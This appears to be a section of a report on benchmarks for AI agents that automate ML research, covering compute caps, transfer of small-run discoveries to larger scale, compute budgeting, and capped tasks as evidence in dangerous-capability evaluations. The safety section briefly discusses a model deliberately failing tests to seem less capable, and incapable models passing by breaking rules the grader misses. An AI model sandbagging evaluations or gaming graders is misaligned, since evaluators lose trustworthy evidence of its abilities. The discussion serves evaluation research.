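Code-Dev is a reasonable way to check during development whether a change to a harness has made the code it produces worse, but a team that wants to claim its agent can replicate papers has to run the code. A smaller set of tasks is better for comparing agents, provided it includes some that the best agents still fail. A lite version will stay useful for longer if it is built from hard problems, as ALE-Bench's is, rather than easy ones.

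Replay is the only one of these methods that tests how an agent schedules long experiments without using a GPU, but it doesn't save any time. Even the careful schedules for the nine tasks take about 52 hours in total. On real hardware they would use about 240 GPU-hours, or roughly $480 at the cheaper H100 rate. With the simulator, a laboratory can run all nine in parallel on ordinary machines and finish in a little over nine hours.

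## Whether results from small training runs hold at larger scale

Many capped tasks ask an agent to improve how a small model trains, using runs of five or ten minutes. Such an improvement may shrink, vanish or become a disadvantage in a larger model or a longer run. Whether the agent's change also helps in a large run is a separate question from whether the agent's skill at finding improvements in small runs would carry over to large ones.

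An agent's discovery can fail to transfer to larger training runs even when the skill that produced it transfers. Suppose an agent works out by careful testing that a five-minute run needs an unusually high learning rate. That rate might ruin a month-long run, but the same careful testing could still find a better one. A laboratory that wants to use an agent's results in its own models needs the discovery to transfer, while a benchmark that compares agents depends mostly on whether the skill does.

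### Why the best settings change

The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the model. Most training programs lower it towards zero by the end of the run, which usually improves the model quickly because smaller steps let it settle. Once the rate is near zero, the model learns very little. A program written for a five-minute run has to lower the rate within five minutes, so the same schedule would waste most of a day-long run.

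The best model size also depends on the training budget. A larger model may need a longer run to outperform a smaller one because it processes fewer examples in the same time, as with Qwen's 24-layer model in 1GC-7RC. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using extra compute mainly to train larger models. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found in the Chinchilla study that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) explains that later work traced the error in the 2020 recommendation partly to the small models used in the experiments.

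Regularization techniques keep a model from memorizing its training examples, often by making training harder. In a short run, the model has little chance to memorize anything, so these techniques may only slow its learning. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that first tuned an image classifier with 5.8 million parameters. Removing mixup, which blends pairs of training images, raised the classifier's accuracy by 0.68 percentage points. In a later model with 22 million parameters, adding mixup raised accuracy by 0.77 points. The larger model also had to distinguish 100 kinds of object instead of 10, so size may not be the main reason for the reversal.

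### Two learning curves that cross

In an invented example, method A learns quickly at first, while method B starts slowly but ends up better. Their losses (lower is better) after *t* minutes of training are:

loss of A = 3.0 + 2 ÷ √*t*

loss of B = 2.8 + 3 ÷ √*t*

| Length of run (invented) | Loss of A | Loss of B | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 4.00 | 4.30 | A |
| 25 minutes | 3.40 | 3.40 | Tie |
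| 100 minutes | 3.20 | 3.10 | B |
| 400 minutes | 3.10 | 2.95 | B |

A benchmark with a four-minute limit would reward an agent for choosing A, even though B takes the lead in longer runs. Repeating the four-minute test wouldn't reveal this, but runs of several lengths would. Between 4 and 25 minutes, B's loss falls by 0.9 and A's by only 0.6, so B is catching up well before it overtakes A.

### Discoveries from five- and ten-minute runs

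The best-known task of this kind is autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made public in March 2026. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) describes a set-up in which a coding agent repeatedly edits a single file and trains a small language model for five minutes after each edit. The score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, and the agent keeps an edit if the score falls.

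*‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments on a 12-layer model in two days and found 20 improvements. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a 24-layer model, which trained 11% faster as a result.

This is good evidence that the changes as a group weren't lucky results from 700 attempts. It doesn't show how many of the 20 helped the larger model, since some could have had no effect or slowed it down. The larger model was also small by current standards. Karpathy expects laboratories to test the most promising ideas at "increasingly larger scales", which would catch some failures before laboratories spent much money on them.

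In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) adapted autoresearch so that agents could pursue nine different goals, such as reaching a set quality in less time or with less text. Each candidate program could train for up to ten minutes on one A100 GPU. To test longer runs, they retrained six programs the agents had found, each from scratch for an hour, without changing anything else. The reference in the table is the program the agents started from.

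| Goal of the ten-minute search | Agent system | Ahead of the reference until about | Bits per byte after 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less training time | Sequential Search | 44 minutes | 0.9662 |
| Less training time | AutoScientists | 46 minutes | 0.9647 |
| Less text | GEAR | 51 minutes | 0.9478 |
| Less text | Sequential Search | 42 minutes | 0.9765 |
| Fewer training steps | AutoScientists | not given | 0.9409 |
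| Fewer training steps | Sequential Search | not given | 0.9365 |
| None (the reference) | | | 0.9295 |

The advantages lasted much longer than the ten minutes in which the agents had tested the programs. After 30 minutes, the GEAR program had matched the quality that the reference reached after nearly 48 minutes. After an hour, however, all six programs were behind the reference.

Much of this reversal probably comes from the learning-rate schedules. The time-saving program from AutoScientists lowered its learning rate to zero after about 24 minutes, so the model stopped learning and scored 0.9647 after both half an hour and an hour. A researcher could have stretched the schedule to fit the full hour, so the reversal doesn't show that the program's other changes stop working in longer runs.

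In a separate test, Chen, Ge and colleagues gave an agent a library of ideas from the short searches and let it combine and modify them using hour-long runs. The result reached 0.9112 bits per byte with the same number of parameters as the reference. Ideas from short runs can therefore be useful even when the programs those runs produce are not. But some of the gain may come from the hour-long search, because an agent running the same search without the library might also have beaten the reference.

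### Do better optimizers stay better?

Human researchers face the same problem when they test new optimizers on small models. Several papers have claimed that a new optimizer trains language models about twice as fast as AdamW, the standard optimizer.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compares AdamW with ten other optimizers on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The Chinchilla study recommends about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, and the models were trained on one to eight times that amount. Speedup is defined as the amount of text AdamW needs to reach a given loss, divided by the amount the other optimizer needs.

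Many of the claimed twofold speedups came from comparisons with a poorly tuned AdamW. In one widely copied recipe for a model with about 100 million parameters, adjusting the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast. Measured by the amount of training text needed, the best alternatives were up to 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW on the smallest models but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues predict that Muon, one of the best optimizers in their tests, would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with the standard amount of text.

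The advantage of the best optimizers shrank in larger models, but at a fixed model size it grew with the amount of training text. Muon was the best with up to four times the standard amount, but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times. A result can therefore hold in a longer run but not in a larger model, or the reverse.

The loss curves of two optimizers can also cross several times while the learning rate is falling. Stopping long runs early and comparing their losses may give the wrong ranking, so Wen and colleagues recommend comparing only finished runs.

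Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that Muon, SOAP and Shampoo stayed close to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. To get this result, they adjusted the learning rate by formula as the model grew and set weight decay, a form of regularization, in inverse proportion to the model's width. The speedup quickly disappeared when the adjustments were wrong.

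Small tuning errors matter so much because loss falls very slowly as compute increases. If loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, a low estimate that Qiu and colleagues cite, then for small changes:

relative change in compute ≈ relative change in loss ÷ 0.05

A 2% difference in loss corresponds to about a 40% difference in compute, so a slightly wrong learning rate could hide a real 1.4x speedup.

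Tuning may explain part of the disagreement between the two studies. Wen and colleagues predicted the best settings for their largest models from the smaller ones. A full search for AdamW found the prediction nearly perfect, but this doesn't show that the predicted settings for Muon were equally good. The studies also used different training text and model designs, which may have contributed to the disagreement.

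When an agent finds a method that works in small training runs, copying its settings to a larger model and seeing no gain is weak evidence against the method. A fair test adjusts the settings of both the new method and the old one for the larger model. More small runs can't replace that test. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) points out that only larger experiments can show whether small results predict large ones.

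### Improvements that need scale

A task with a compute cap can also fail to reveal an improvement that matters only in large runs. Earlier research estimated that better algorithms made language-model training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known improvements from a small model, one or several at a time, they could account for less than a 10-fold gain.

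Training models of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters, showed that most of the gains did not grow with scale. A modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, improved with scale at almost the same rate as one without the main refinements made since 2017. But the advantage of transformers over LSTMs, the earlier standard design, grew from 7.9 times at a high loss to 29 times at a lower one.

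Gundlach and colleagues then extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² calculations, which is about what a typical notable model used for training in 2023. This gives a total gain of about 3,360 times:

| Source of the gain | Factor at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with transformers | 352 |
| Balancing model size and data as in the Chinchilla study | 3.7 |
| Changes whose benefit stays about the same at every scale | 2.6 |

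The first two rows account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. The exact factors are uncertain because they are extrapolated from tiny models to training runs many thousands of times larger. Gundlach and colleagues also note that better settings for LSTMs could shrink the gap.

Many small refinements seem to work about equally well at every scale, so an agent that finds one in a short, capped run may well have found something useful. The most valuable changes are harder to recognize in such runs. An agent that invented something like the transformer might see only a modest gain in five minutes of training, or even a loss, and discard the idea.

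Gains from separate changes don't simply multiply. The individual improvements that Gundlach and colleagues measured would multiply to a 21.7-fold gain, but together they gave only a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the gains from an agent's successful experiments can therefore exaggerate its progress, even at a fixed scale.

### Contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, the contest behind the expenditure-horizon estimates above, offers a longer record of small-scale discoveries. By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records and made training 31 times faster. Relatively simple ideas, such as switching to a faster library, account for a factor of about 21, and deeper ones for the remaining factor of about 1.5. Ideas taken directly from papers or libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adapted ideas 3.0 times and new inventions 1.6 times. Sorting ideas into these categories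 takes some judgment, but most of the progress clearly came from ideas that already existed elsewhere.

Muon is the main example of a discovery from the contest that was later used in large-scale training. It first appeared in the contest's third record, on a model with 124 million parameters, and Moonshot later used a variant to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion. This shows that an idea from a small benchmark can be useful at that scale, but not how much time it saves there.

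People invented Muon. Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent together with a person:

| Agent | Main contribution |
|---|---|
| Hiverge | Better communication between GPUs and a change to the model's skip connections |
| Locus | A faster GPU program for calculating the loss |
| Aster | More efficient memory access on the GPU |
| Station | A higher minimum learning rate and shorter texts early in training |

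None of these was a deep new idea, but neither were many recent human contributions. Four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people, especially since nobody has published how much people guided the agents or how many attempts failed.

Station also found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of its settings for months, a bug the human contributors had missed. Fixing it does nothing for other training programs, but the ability to notice such bugs would be useful at any scale.

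### From small models to production training

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents searched for better ways to train a strong model using labels from a weaker one. This is a small-scale version of people supervising an AI more capable than they are. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (best achievable score − teacher's score)

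The best achievable score comes from training the strong model on correct labels. A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well with the teacher's labels as with correct ones.

The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion, small enough for each training run to take less than two hours. Two researchers spent seven days on existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The agents had developed their methods on conversation data. Their best method scored 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on coding, and their second-best made coding results worse.

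Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant. The method estimates when the weak teacher is likely to be wrong, partly from the strong model's own preferences, and corrects the labels before training. The announcement calls it the agents' most effective method, but *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) identifies it as one with a PGR of 0.78.

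The strong model's preferences on the production data were too weak to correct many labels. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect this was because they measured those preferences by asking the model only to choose between A and B, without reasoning first. The test also changed the model, the data and the training system at once, so it shows that this discovery didn't transfer in its original form, but not that the larger scale was the cause.

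A later study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), found better transfer over a smaller range. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and flattery, in small models. Each attempt used about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. For all ten behaviors, the selected method still helped when the researchers applied it to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In some cases the larger model also came from a different developer, which strengthens the result. But the comparison was with a model that had received no such training, so it doesn't show that these methods would still beat other methods at the larger size.

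### Testing the skill directly

To find out whether an agent's skill transfers, researchers have to let it search at the larger scale. Chen, Wen and Kirchner did this by asking Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released model.

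The 65% is somewhat inflated because it is the best of many attempts on the same kind of test that guided the search. Still, an agent made progress on a production-grade model even though the earlier study's method had failed on one. The two studies used different agents and tasks, so they are not a controlled comparison of discovery and skill.

The agent that tuned image classifiers did less well when the scale changed. It carried its old settings into the larger experiment and rechecked them only after a person prompted it to. An agent could do very well on a benchmark that tests only one scale and still have this weakness.

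*AutoLLMResearch* (2026) describes a way to teach the missing skill, in which agents practice choosing settings in cheap experiments and then have to choose them for expensive ones. In one case, the practice models had 22 to 24 layers and the test models had 34 to 36, and the best widths from practice weren't available in the test, so the agent couldn't copy an old answer. In another case, the agent learned to reason that larger models need lower learning rates. This is encouraging, but an agent that states a sensible rule may still apply it badly.

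| What researchers do | What the result bears on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Run an agent's finished method in a larger or longer run | Discovery | Karpathy's 24-layer model |
| Let the agent search again at the larger scale | Skill | Claude Sonnet 5 on Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Train an agent on cheap experiments and test it on expensive ones | Skill, and whether it can be taught | *AutoLLMResearch* |
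| Rank the same agents at both scales | Whether a capped benchmark picks the right agent | None of these studies |

Checking whether agents rank the same in longer training runs would be affordable at a moderate scale. *Auto-Research Arena* allows 100 experiments per search, or about 17 GPU-hours with ten-minute runs. With hour-long runs, a search would take 100 GPU-hours. One search by each of six agents on one goal would therefore take 600 GPU-hours, or about $1,200 at the H100 price used earlier, plus model fees. Distinguishing skill from luck would require several searches per agent, and an hour is still very short compared with production training. But if the ranking changed between ten-minute and hour-long runs, there would be little reason to trust the ten-minute ranking for even longer runs.

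## Deciding how to spend a compute budget

An agent that has enough compute for a hundred ten-minute training runs can test nearly every idea it has. When runs take hours, it has to choose which ideas to test. Benchmarks with very short experiments rarely require that choice, so their scores provide little evidence about how well an agent would make it.

### Choosing, sizing and stopping experiments

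Suppose an agent has 40 GPU-hours and 16 ideas for improving a model, and that testing an idea properly takes eight GPU-hours (these numbers are invented). Testing all 16 would take 128 GPU-hours, but the agent has enough for only five. If it picks five at random, the best idea will be among them 31% of the time.

A better plan is to train every version for one hour and then continue the best three for another seven hours each. This takes 37 hours and finds the best idea whenever it is among the top three after an hour. For this, the agent has to choose the ideas, decide how long the trial runs should be and stop the ones that fall behind. It also has to judge the ideas on weak evidence. If two runs of the same idea differ by more than the gap between third and fourth place, the choice between those two is close to random.

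If each test took five minutes, all 16 would take 80 minutes. The agent could run them all and keep the best result, so a good planner and a bad one would score the same.

Researchers often call this kind of judgment research taste. *TastyBench*, a proposal for measuring it in language models, separates strategic taste (picking a worthwhile problem) from tactical taste (designing experiments and interpreting their results). The decisions in the example depend on tactical taste.

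### How TasteVal works

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures tactical taste separately from coding ability by dividing the work between two agents. The model under test, the Researcher, describes experiments in words and never writes or runs their code. The Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, implements each experiment, runs it on one H100 and reports the results. An automated monitor rejects any description so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions.

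Each run has 40 hours of GPU time and 120 hours of real time. Only time when the GPU is busy counts towards the 40 hours, so the Researcher can think between experiments without using them up. It runs one experiment at a time and can watch the results as they arrive and cancel an experiment that looks bad.

The eight tasks are open-ended and secret. They include choosing training data, training language models and making a model resist malicious prompts. In a published example that is not in the benchmark, the Researcher has to select 500 million tokens from about five billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages. The Coder then trains a model with 33.5 million parameters on the selection, and the score is the average loss, with each language counting equally. An equal share would be about 55 million tokens per language, but the Zulu text contains only 12 million. The Researcher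 has to find out whether repeating the Zulu text more than four times is better than giving Zulu a smaller share.

For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task. The experts directed the same Coder under the same limits, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results. The best attempt on each task became the expert baseline.

### The compute multiplier

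The efficiency measure is called the compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = expert's GPU-hours to reach a score ÷ model's GPU-hours to reach the same score

Two runs rarely end with the same score, so the comparison uses the time each took to reach the worse of the two final scores. The run that ended with that score counts as having used its whole budget. Suppose the expert and the model each have 40 hours. If the expert finishes with a score that the model reached after 20 hours, the multiplier is 40 ÷ 20 = 2. If the model finishes with a score that the expert reached after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25.

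The average multiplier is a geometric mean, so a 4 on one task and a 0.25 on another average to 1. Comparing experts with much weaker or stronger models takes an extra step. Once a model has beaten the expert's best score, a direct comparison measures only how fast it reached that score. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0 and convert the result into expert units.

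Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models, at 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every 3.0 months (interval 1.7 to 5.0), compared with every 14 months before that. The estimate for any one model is less certain than the trend, because there are only eight tasks and multipliers can differ by orders of magnitude between them.

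The comparison favors the experts because the baseline is usually the best of about three attempts, with an average of three experts per task, while a model's result is an average over six runs. Opus 5.5's lead over a typical expert is therefore probably larger than 2.3.

Opus 5.5's lead in final score was much smaller. It improved on a weak starting solution by 14% more than the experts did. By this measure, models have doubled their results only every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration. The two findings are compatible, because a small improvement late in a run can take many GPU-hours. A model that finishes slightly ahead may therefore have reached the expert's final score much earlier in the run.

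### How models and experts spent the 40 hours

In the best expert attempts, the experts proposed about 49 experiments and canceled about five. Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 per run and canceled one or two. Claude Fable 5.1, with a multiplier of 1.7, also proposed about 24. It rarely stopped an experiment unless the code had a bug, and it often bundled several training runs into one, while the experts typically changed one thing at a time.

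The experts were also better at judging whether an improvement was real. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement from a single run that was smaller than this variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. This suggests that the newest models lead more because they find good ideas quickly than because they read the evidence carefully.

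Agents have also become better at making progress late in the budget. GPT-5 improved its solution after the 30th GPU-hour in 21% of runs, and Fable 5.1 did so in 43%. A benchmark with a two-hour limit could not have shown this difference.

### Limits of TasteVal

Jaffe and Sherburn give several reasons why the multiplier may overstate how well models would do in a frontier laboratory. The tasks use one GPU, and scoring is precise and usually takes less than ten minutes. Real research often has no such score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.06. Neither drop was statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts never tried these harder versions.

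The benchmark also supplies the problem, so it doesn't test whether a model can choose a good one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) came closer to testing this by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% agreement between people. A model that uses its compute budget well may therefore still be poor at choosing a research problem.

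Future progress could also be slower than the trend implies. None of the 540 sampled final solutions from the models contained a component new to the literature. Most followed a known recipe or combined several. If further gains require new ideas, the three-month doublings may not continue.

Other limits could make the models look worse than they are. Jaffe and Sherburn did little to tune the harnesses, and an Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert attempt. An agent with the expert's dollar budget might do much better. Dividing the labor seems to have done little harm. Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 when it directed the Coder and 0.80 when it did everything itself, a difference well within the margin of error.

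All these results apply to serial compute, meaning one experiment at a time. A multiplier of 2 means reaching a score in half the time on the same GPU. It doesn't show that the agent could manage with half as many GPUs, or that it could plan work for a whole cluster.

### A thousand GPU-hours each

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave each of ten agents six days, 1,000 GPU-hours and $300 for model fees to turn the same 30-billion-parameter base model into a useful assistant. The agents shared 64 GPUs on a cluster and their jobs queued, so the size of a job affected when it could start. One eight-GPU job from Kimi K3 waited almost 31 hours.

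In the table, benchmark progress is the share of the gap between the base model and Nvidia's own assistant version that the agent closed, taken as the median over 12 benchmarks. The human rating comes from blind votes, adjusted for answer length and formatting. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of votes.

| Agent | GPU-hours used | Benchmark progress | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
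| Muse Spark 1.3 | 1,000 | 45% | 938 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 999 | 41% | 887 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 974 | 42% | 1,025 |
| GLM-5.3 | 932 | 52% | 1,024 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 761 | 76% | 1,095 |
| Kimi K3 | 666 | 35% | 982 |
| Step 5 Preview | 637 | 32% | 934 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 613 | 57% | 1,002 |
| Grok 4.7 | 303 | 47% | 1,038 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19 | 41% | 981 |

GPU-hours had a rank correlation of −0.21 with human rating and a correlation of −0.01 with benchmark progress. With only ten agents, any correlation weaker than about 0.65, positive or negative, could easily be due to chance. The 95% interval around −0.21 runs from roughly −0.75 to 0.5, so the data are compatible with a fairly strong relationship in either direction.

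A single agent can also change the result. Without DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the correlation with human ratings would be about 0.05. The model that agent trained had the lowest rating, probably in part because its typical answer was only 61 tokens long. In a second stage, the agent saw people's votes and trained the model further. The typical answer grew to 508 tokens, and the model gained 172 points relative to Nvidia's assistant.

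Even with a hundred agents, a correlation near zero would not show that extra compute is useless. Weaker agents may use more compute because they need more attempts, as with the script counts in 1GC-7RC, and each agent could still do better with a larger budget. Other limits also affected how much compute the agents used. Grok 4.7 had spent its $300 on model fees by hour 102 and left 698 GPU-hours unused, and two agents joined about two days late.

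The table does show that spending the whole budget was neither necessary nor sufficient for a good result. A direct test would give the same agent several different budgets. *RSIGym* (2026), an environment for agents that improve AI models, makes this possible by charging every service the agent uses to one budget. The agent can check its balance at any time, and experimenters can change the total without changing the task.

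### Stopping too early

Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours because its model had answered 59 of 60 questions correctly on a test the agent had written itself. That score left too little room for improvement to show whether further training would help. The agent needed a harder test to decide sensibly what to do with the other 981 GPU-hours.

Agents also left resources unused in a study of open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days, $3,000 in model credit and additional GPU credit for each. Both runs ended with more than half of the model credit unspent, although the agents could see their balance and had instructions encouraging them to use it. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction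 after that. The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers.

Two papers are too few to estimate a failure rate, and more money might not have helped agents that had run out of good ideas. But the behavior would be hard to notice under a 30-minute limit, because every agent stops early.

### The price of a poor choice

*Athanor*, the 104-hour post-training project, cost about $11,900, of which about $10,800 went to GPU time and $1,074, or 9%, to the agents' inference. Four Claude Opus 5.5 agents, each with eight GPUs, improved a 4-billion-parameter base model until its average score on six tasks was about level with that of the developer's own assistant version.

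Most of the money went on the last few points:

| Best score so far | Total spent | Cost per additional point |
|---|---|---|
| About 50, from a start of 16 | $1,100 | About $30 |
| About 60 | $2,400 | About $130 |
| 66 | $10,300 | About $1,300 |

Later improvements are harder to find, so needing more compute for each one doesn't mean that the agents chose badly. Differences between candidates had also become small enough for luck to affect their ranking, so the agents evaluated 23 of their best models again. For 19 of them, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones.

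At these prices, doubling the inference bill would pay for itself if it reduced GPU time by 10%. Extra inference is much harder to recoup this way when GPU time is almost free. On PaperBench, an attempt with o1 cost about $400 in model fees and at most $24 in GPU time, so saving all of the GPU time would pay for at most about 6% more inference.

An agent on a benchmark where runs take little compute therefore has good reason to run everything and think less. This habit can waste compute on real hardware, where Pakhomov and colleagues found that agents without help spent only 52% of their GPU time on necessary work. Training agents on such tasks may even strengthen the habit, since the score doesn't penalize unnecessary runs.

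Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether more thinking saves compute. They made Claude Opus 5.0 keep working during each experiment until it had written 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. It began to predict results and set stopping conditions, and it canceled 3.4 experiments per run instead of 1.3. It became 1.38 times as compute-efficient, but the interval, 0.86 to 2.18, includes no improvement.

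A 1.38-fold gain means using about 28% less GPU time. In TasteVal, this would save $28 of the $100 that 40 GPU-hours cost, but the extra thinking raised the total cost of a run by 53%, or more than $50. In a project with *Athanor*'s costs, the same percentage reduction would save about $3,000, nearly three times the agents' inference bill.

### When a small budget forces choices

A small budget also forces an agent to choose which ideas to test, perhaps more than a large one does, if the budget is small relative to what the experiments need. In the invented example, testing 16 ideas for eight hours each would take 3.2 times the 40-hour budget. If each test took five minutes and the budget were 30 minutes, testing them all would take 2.7 times the budget. The agent would face almost the same problem with a tiny fraction of the compute.

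The budget can also be too tight. If the shortest informative run takes eight hours and the limit is four, the agent can't learn anything from an experiment and has to guess. A tight limit tests how well the agent chooses experiments only if the task leaves that choice to the agent. *SUPER* allows four to six complete runs, but its instructions already name the experiment and its settings.

Existing benchmarks vary widely in how often an agent has to choose between ideas. Karpathy's autoresearch agent ran 700 experiments in two days, so it seldom had to choose between two ideas. In the two-hour image-classification task of 1GC-7RC, Claude Opus 4.7 launched only about four training scripts, so each choice mattered a lot.

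*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang et al., 2026) tested this kind of choice on five tasks about training language models. Agents normally got three runs of a model with 345 million parameters. In the test, they could divide the compute of the first two runs among smaller models and shorter runs. That compute was enough for 13 runs of the smallest model, with 51 million parameters, on the same amount of text. Most of the five agents did worse with this freedom. Only GPT-5.4 improved, and it used little of the budget, while Claude Opus 4.6 used a lot of it and still did worse. The agents ran on models from early 2026, and the trend in TasteVal suggests that current models would do better.

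There is some evidence that a smaller budget can rank agents almost as well as a large one. Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated the multipliers as if every TasteVal run had ended early. The ranking after 5 GPU-hours had a correlation of 0.94 with the full ranking, and the correlation was at least 0.97 from 10 hours on. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, the GPU time for each run would cost $12.50 with the 5-hour limit instead of $100.

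This result has two weaknesses. First, the models range from GPT-4 to Opus 5.5, whose multipliers differ by a factor of about 85, so even a crude test would put most of them in the right order. Second, as with any score taken partway through a run, the agents were planning for the full time, so some might have adapted better than others to a real 5-hour limit.

A small budget works best for testing how an agent chooses experiments if it counts only GPU time, as in TasteVal, because the agent can then work out which experiment is worth running without using up the budget.

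## Capped tasks as evidence in safety assessments

AI companies also use small research tasks to judge whether a new model is dangerous. One concern is that a model could speed up AI development enough to threaten international security. Measuring this directly could take months, so developers have used rule-out evaluations, tests chosen so that failure is good evidence that a model lacks the capability. This only works if a capable model would almost always pass, and a compute cap can make that less certain.

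### When a failure is reassuring

Suppose that, before testing, there is a 20% chance that a model has the dangerous capability. A capable model would fail the test 5% of the time and an incapable one 90% of the time (these numbers are invented). Bayes' rule gives the chance that a model is capable after it fails:

P(capable, given a failure) = (0.20 × 0.05) ÷ (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.90) = 0.01 ÷ 0.73 ≈ 1.4%

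Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would be capable and 800 would not. Ten of the capable models and 720 of the incapable ones would fail, so only 10 of the 730 failures would come from capable models.

Suppose the cap adds obstacles unrelated to the capability, such as a library that won't install without a GPU, and capable models fail 40% of the time. Then 80 capable models fail along with the 720 incapable ones, so a model that fails has a 10% chance of being capable, about seven times the earlier figure.

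A 40% failure rate for capable models is plausible, because GPT-5's score on *SUPER* fell substantially in a different harness and many of the newer Claude models' failures on CORE-Bench were timeouts.

Running more attempts only helps rule out bad luck as the cause of failure. A capable model with an independent 40% chance of failing each attempt would fail five in a row only about 1% of the time, but a missing library would make all five fail.

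The starting probability matters too. If evaluators think a model has a 50% chance of being capable, a failure lowers that to 5% on the good test and 31% on the one with extra obstacles. As models improve and the starting probability rises, the same failure becomes less reassuring.

Developers can't easily measure how often a capable model would fail a capped task, because there may be no model known to have the capability. Testing human experts under the same limits is a reasonable substitute, since a cap that stops many experts would probably stop some capable models too. Developers can also test several versions of a model and use the best scores. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.5, according to the model's *System Card* (2025), a report on its abilities and risks released alongside it. Some of the versions had no safety training, so they were less likely to fail by refusing a task.

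A model might also fail on purpose to appear less capable, which would make a failure weaker evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the company's monitoring found no instances of this.

### When a pass proves little

With the first set of invented numbers, 190 capable models and 80 incapable ones would pass, so a pass would raise the chance that a model is capable from 20% to 70%. That would be fairly strong evidence, but only because incapable models rarely pass in this example.

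A small task usually tests only a small part of the dangerous capability. A model that can make a program faster in an afternoon may still be unable to run a research project for months. If 80% of incapable models pass, the calculation becomes:

P(capable, given a pass) = (0.20 × 0.95) ÷ (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.80) = 0.19 ÷ 0.83 ≈ 23%

The pass has barely changed the probability from its initial 20%. When a test saturates, capable and incapable models are equally likely to pass, so a pass doesn't change the probability at all.

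An incapable model can pass a short task because it saw similar tasks in training, made dozens of quick attempts, or broke the rules in a way the grader missed. Raising the passing score makes it harder to pass in these ways, but more models that have the capability will also fail, so failing becomes weaker evidence that a model lacks it.

How strong a pass is as evidence also depends on how demanding the capability threshold is. In 2025, Anthropic's threshold was a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. By July 2026, it was a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that dramatically accelerated AI progress. Far more models can pass a one-day task without meeting the 2026 threshold than without meeting the 2025 one, so a pass is even weaker evidence that a model has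 crossed the 2026 threshold.

### Speeding up a small training run

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (May 2025) lists six tasks in the company's main suite of AI research tests: speeding up GPU kernels, forecasting time series, solving a text-based reinforcement-learning problem, speeding up language-model training, training a four-legged robot by reinforcement learning, and writing a compiler for a new programming language.

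The language-model task uses only CPUs. The agent receives working code that trains a small language model and tries to make it run faster. Its score is the average speedup:

speedup = original running time ÷ new running time

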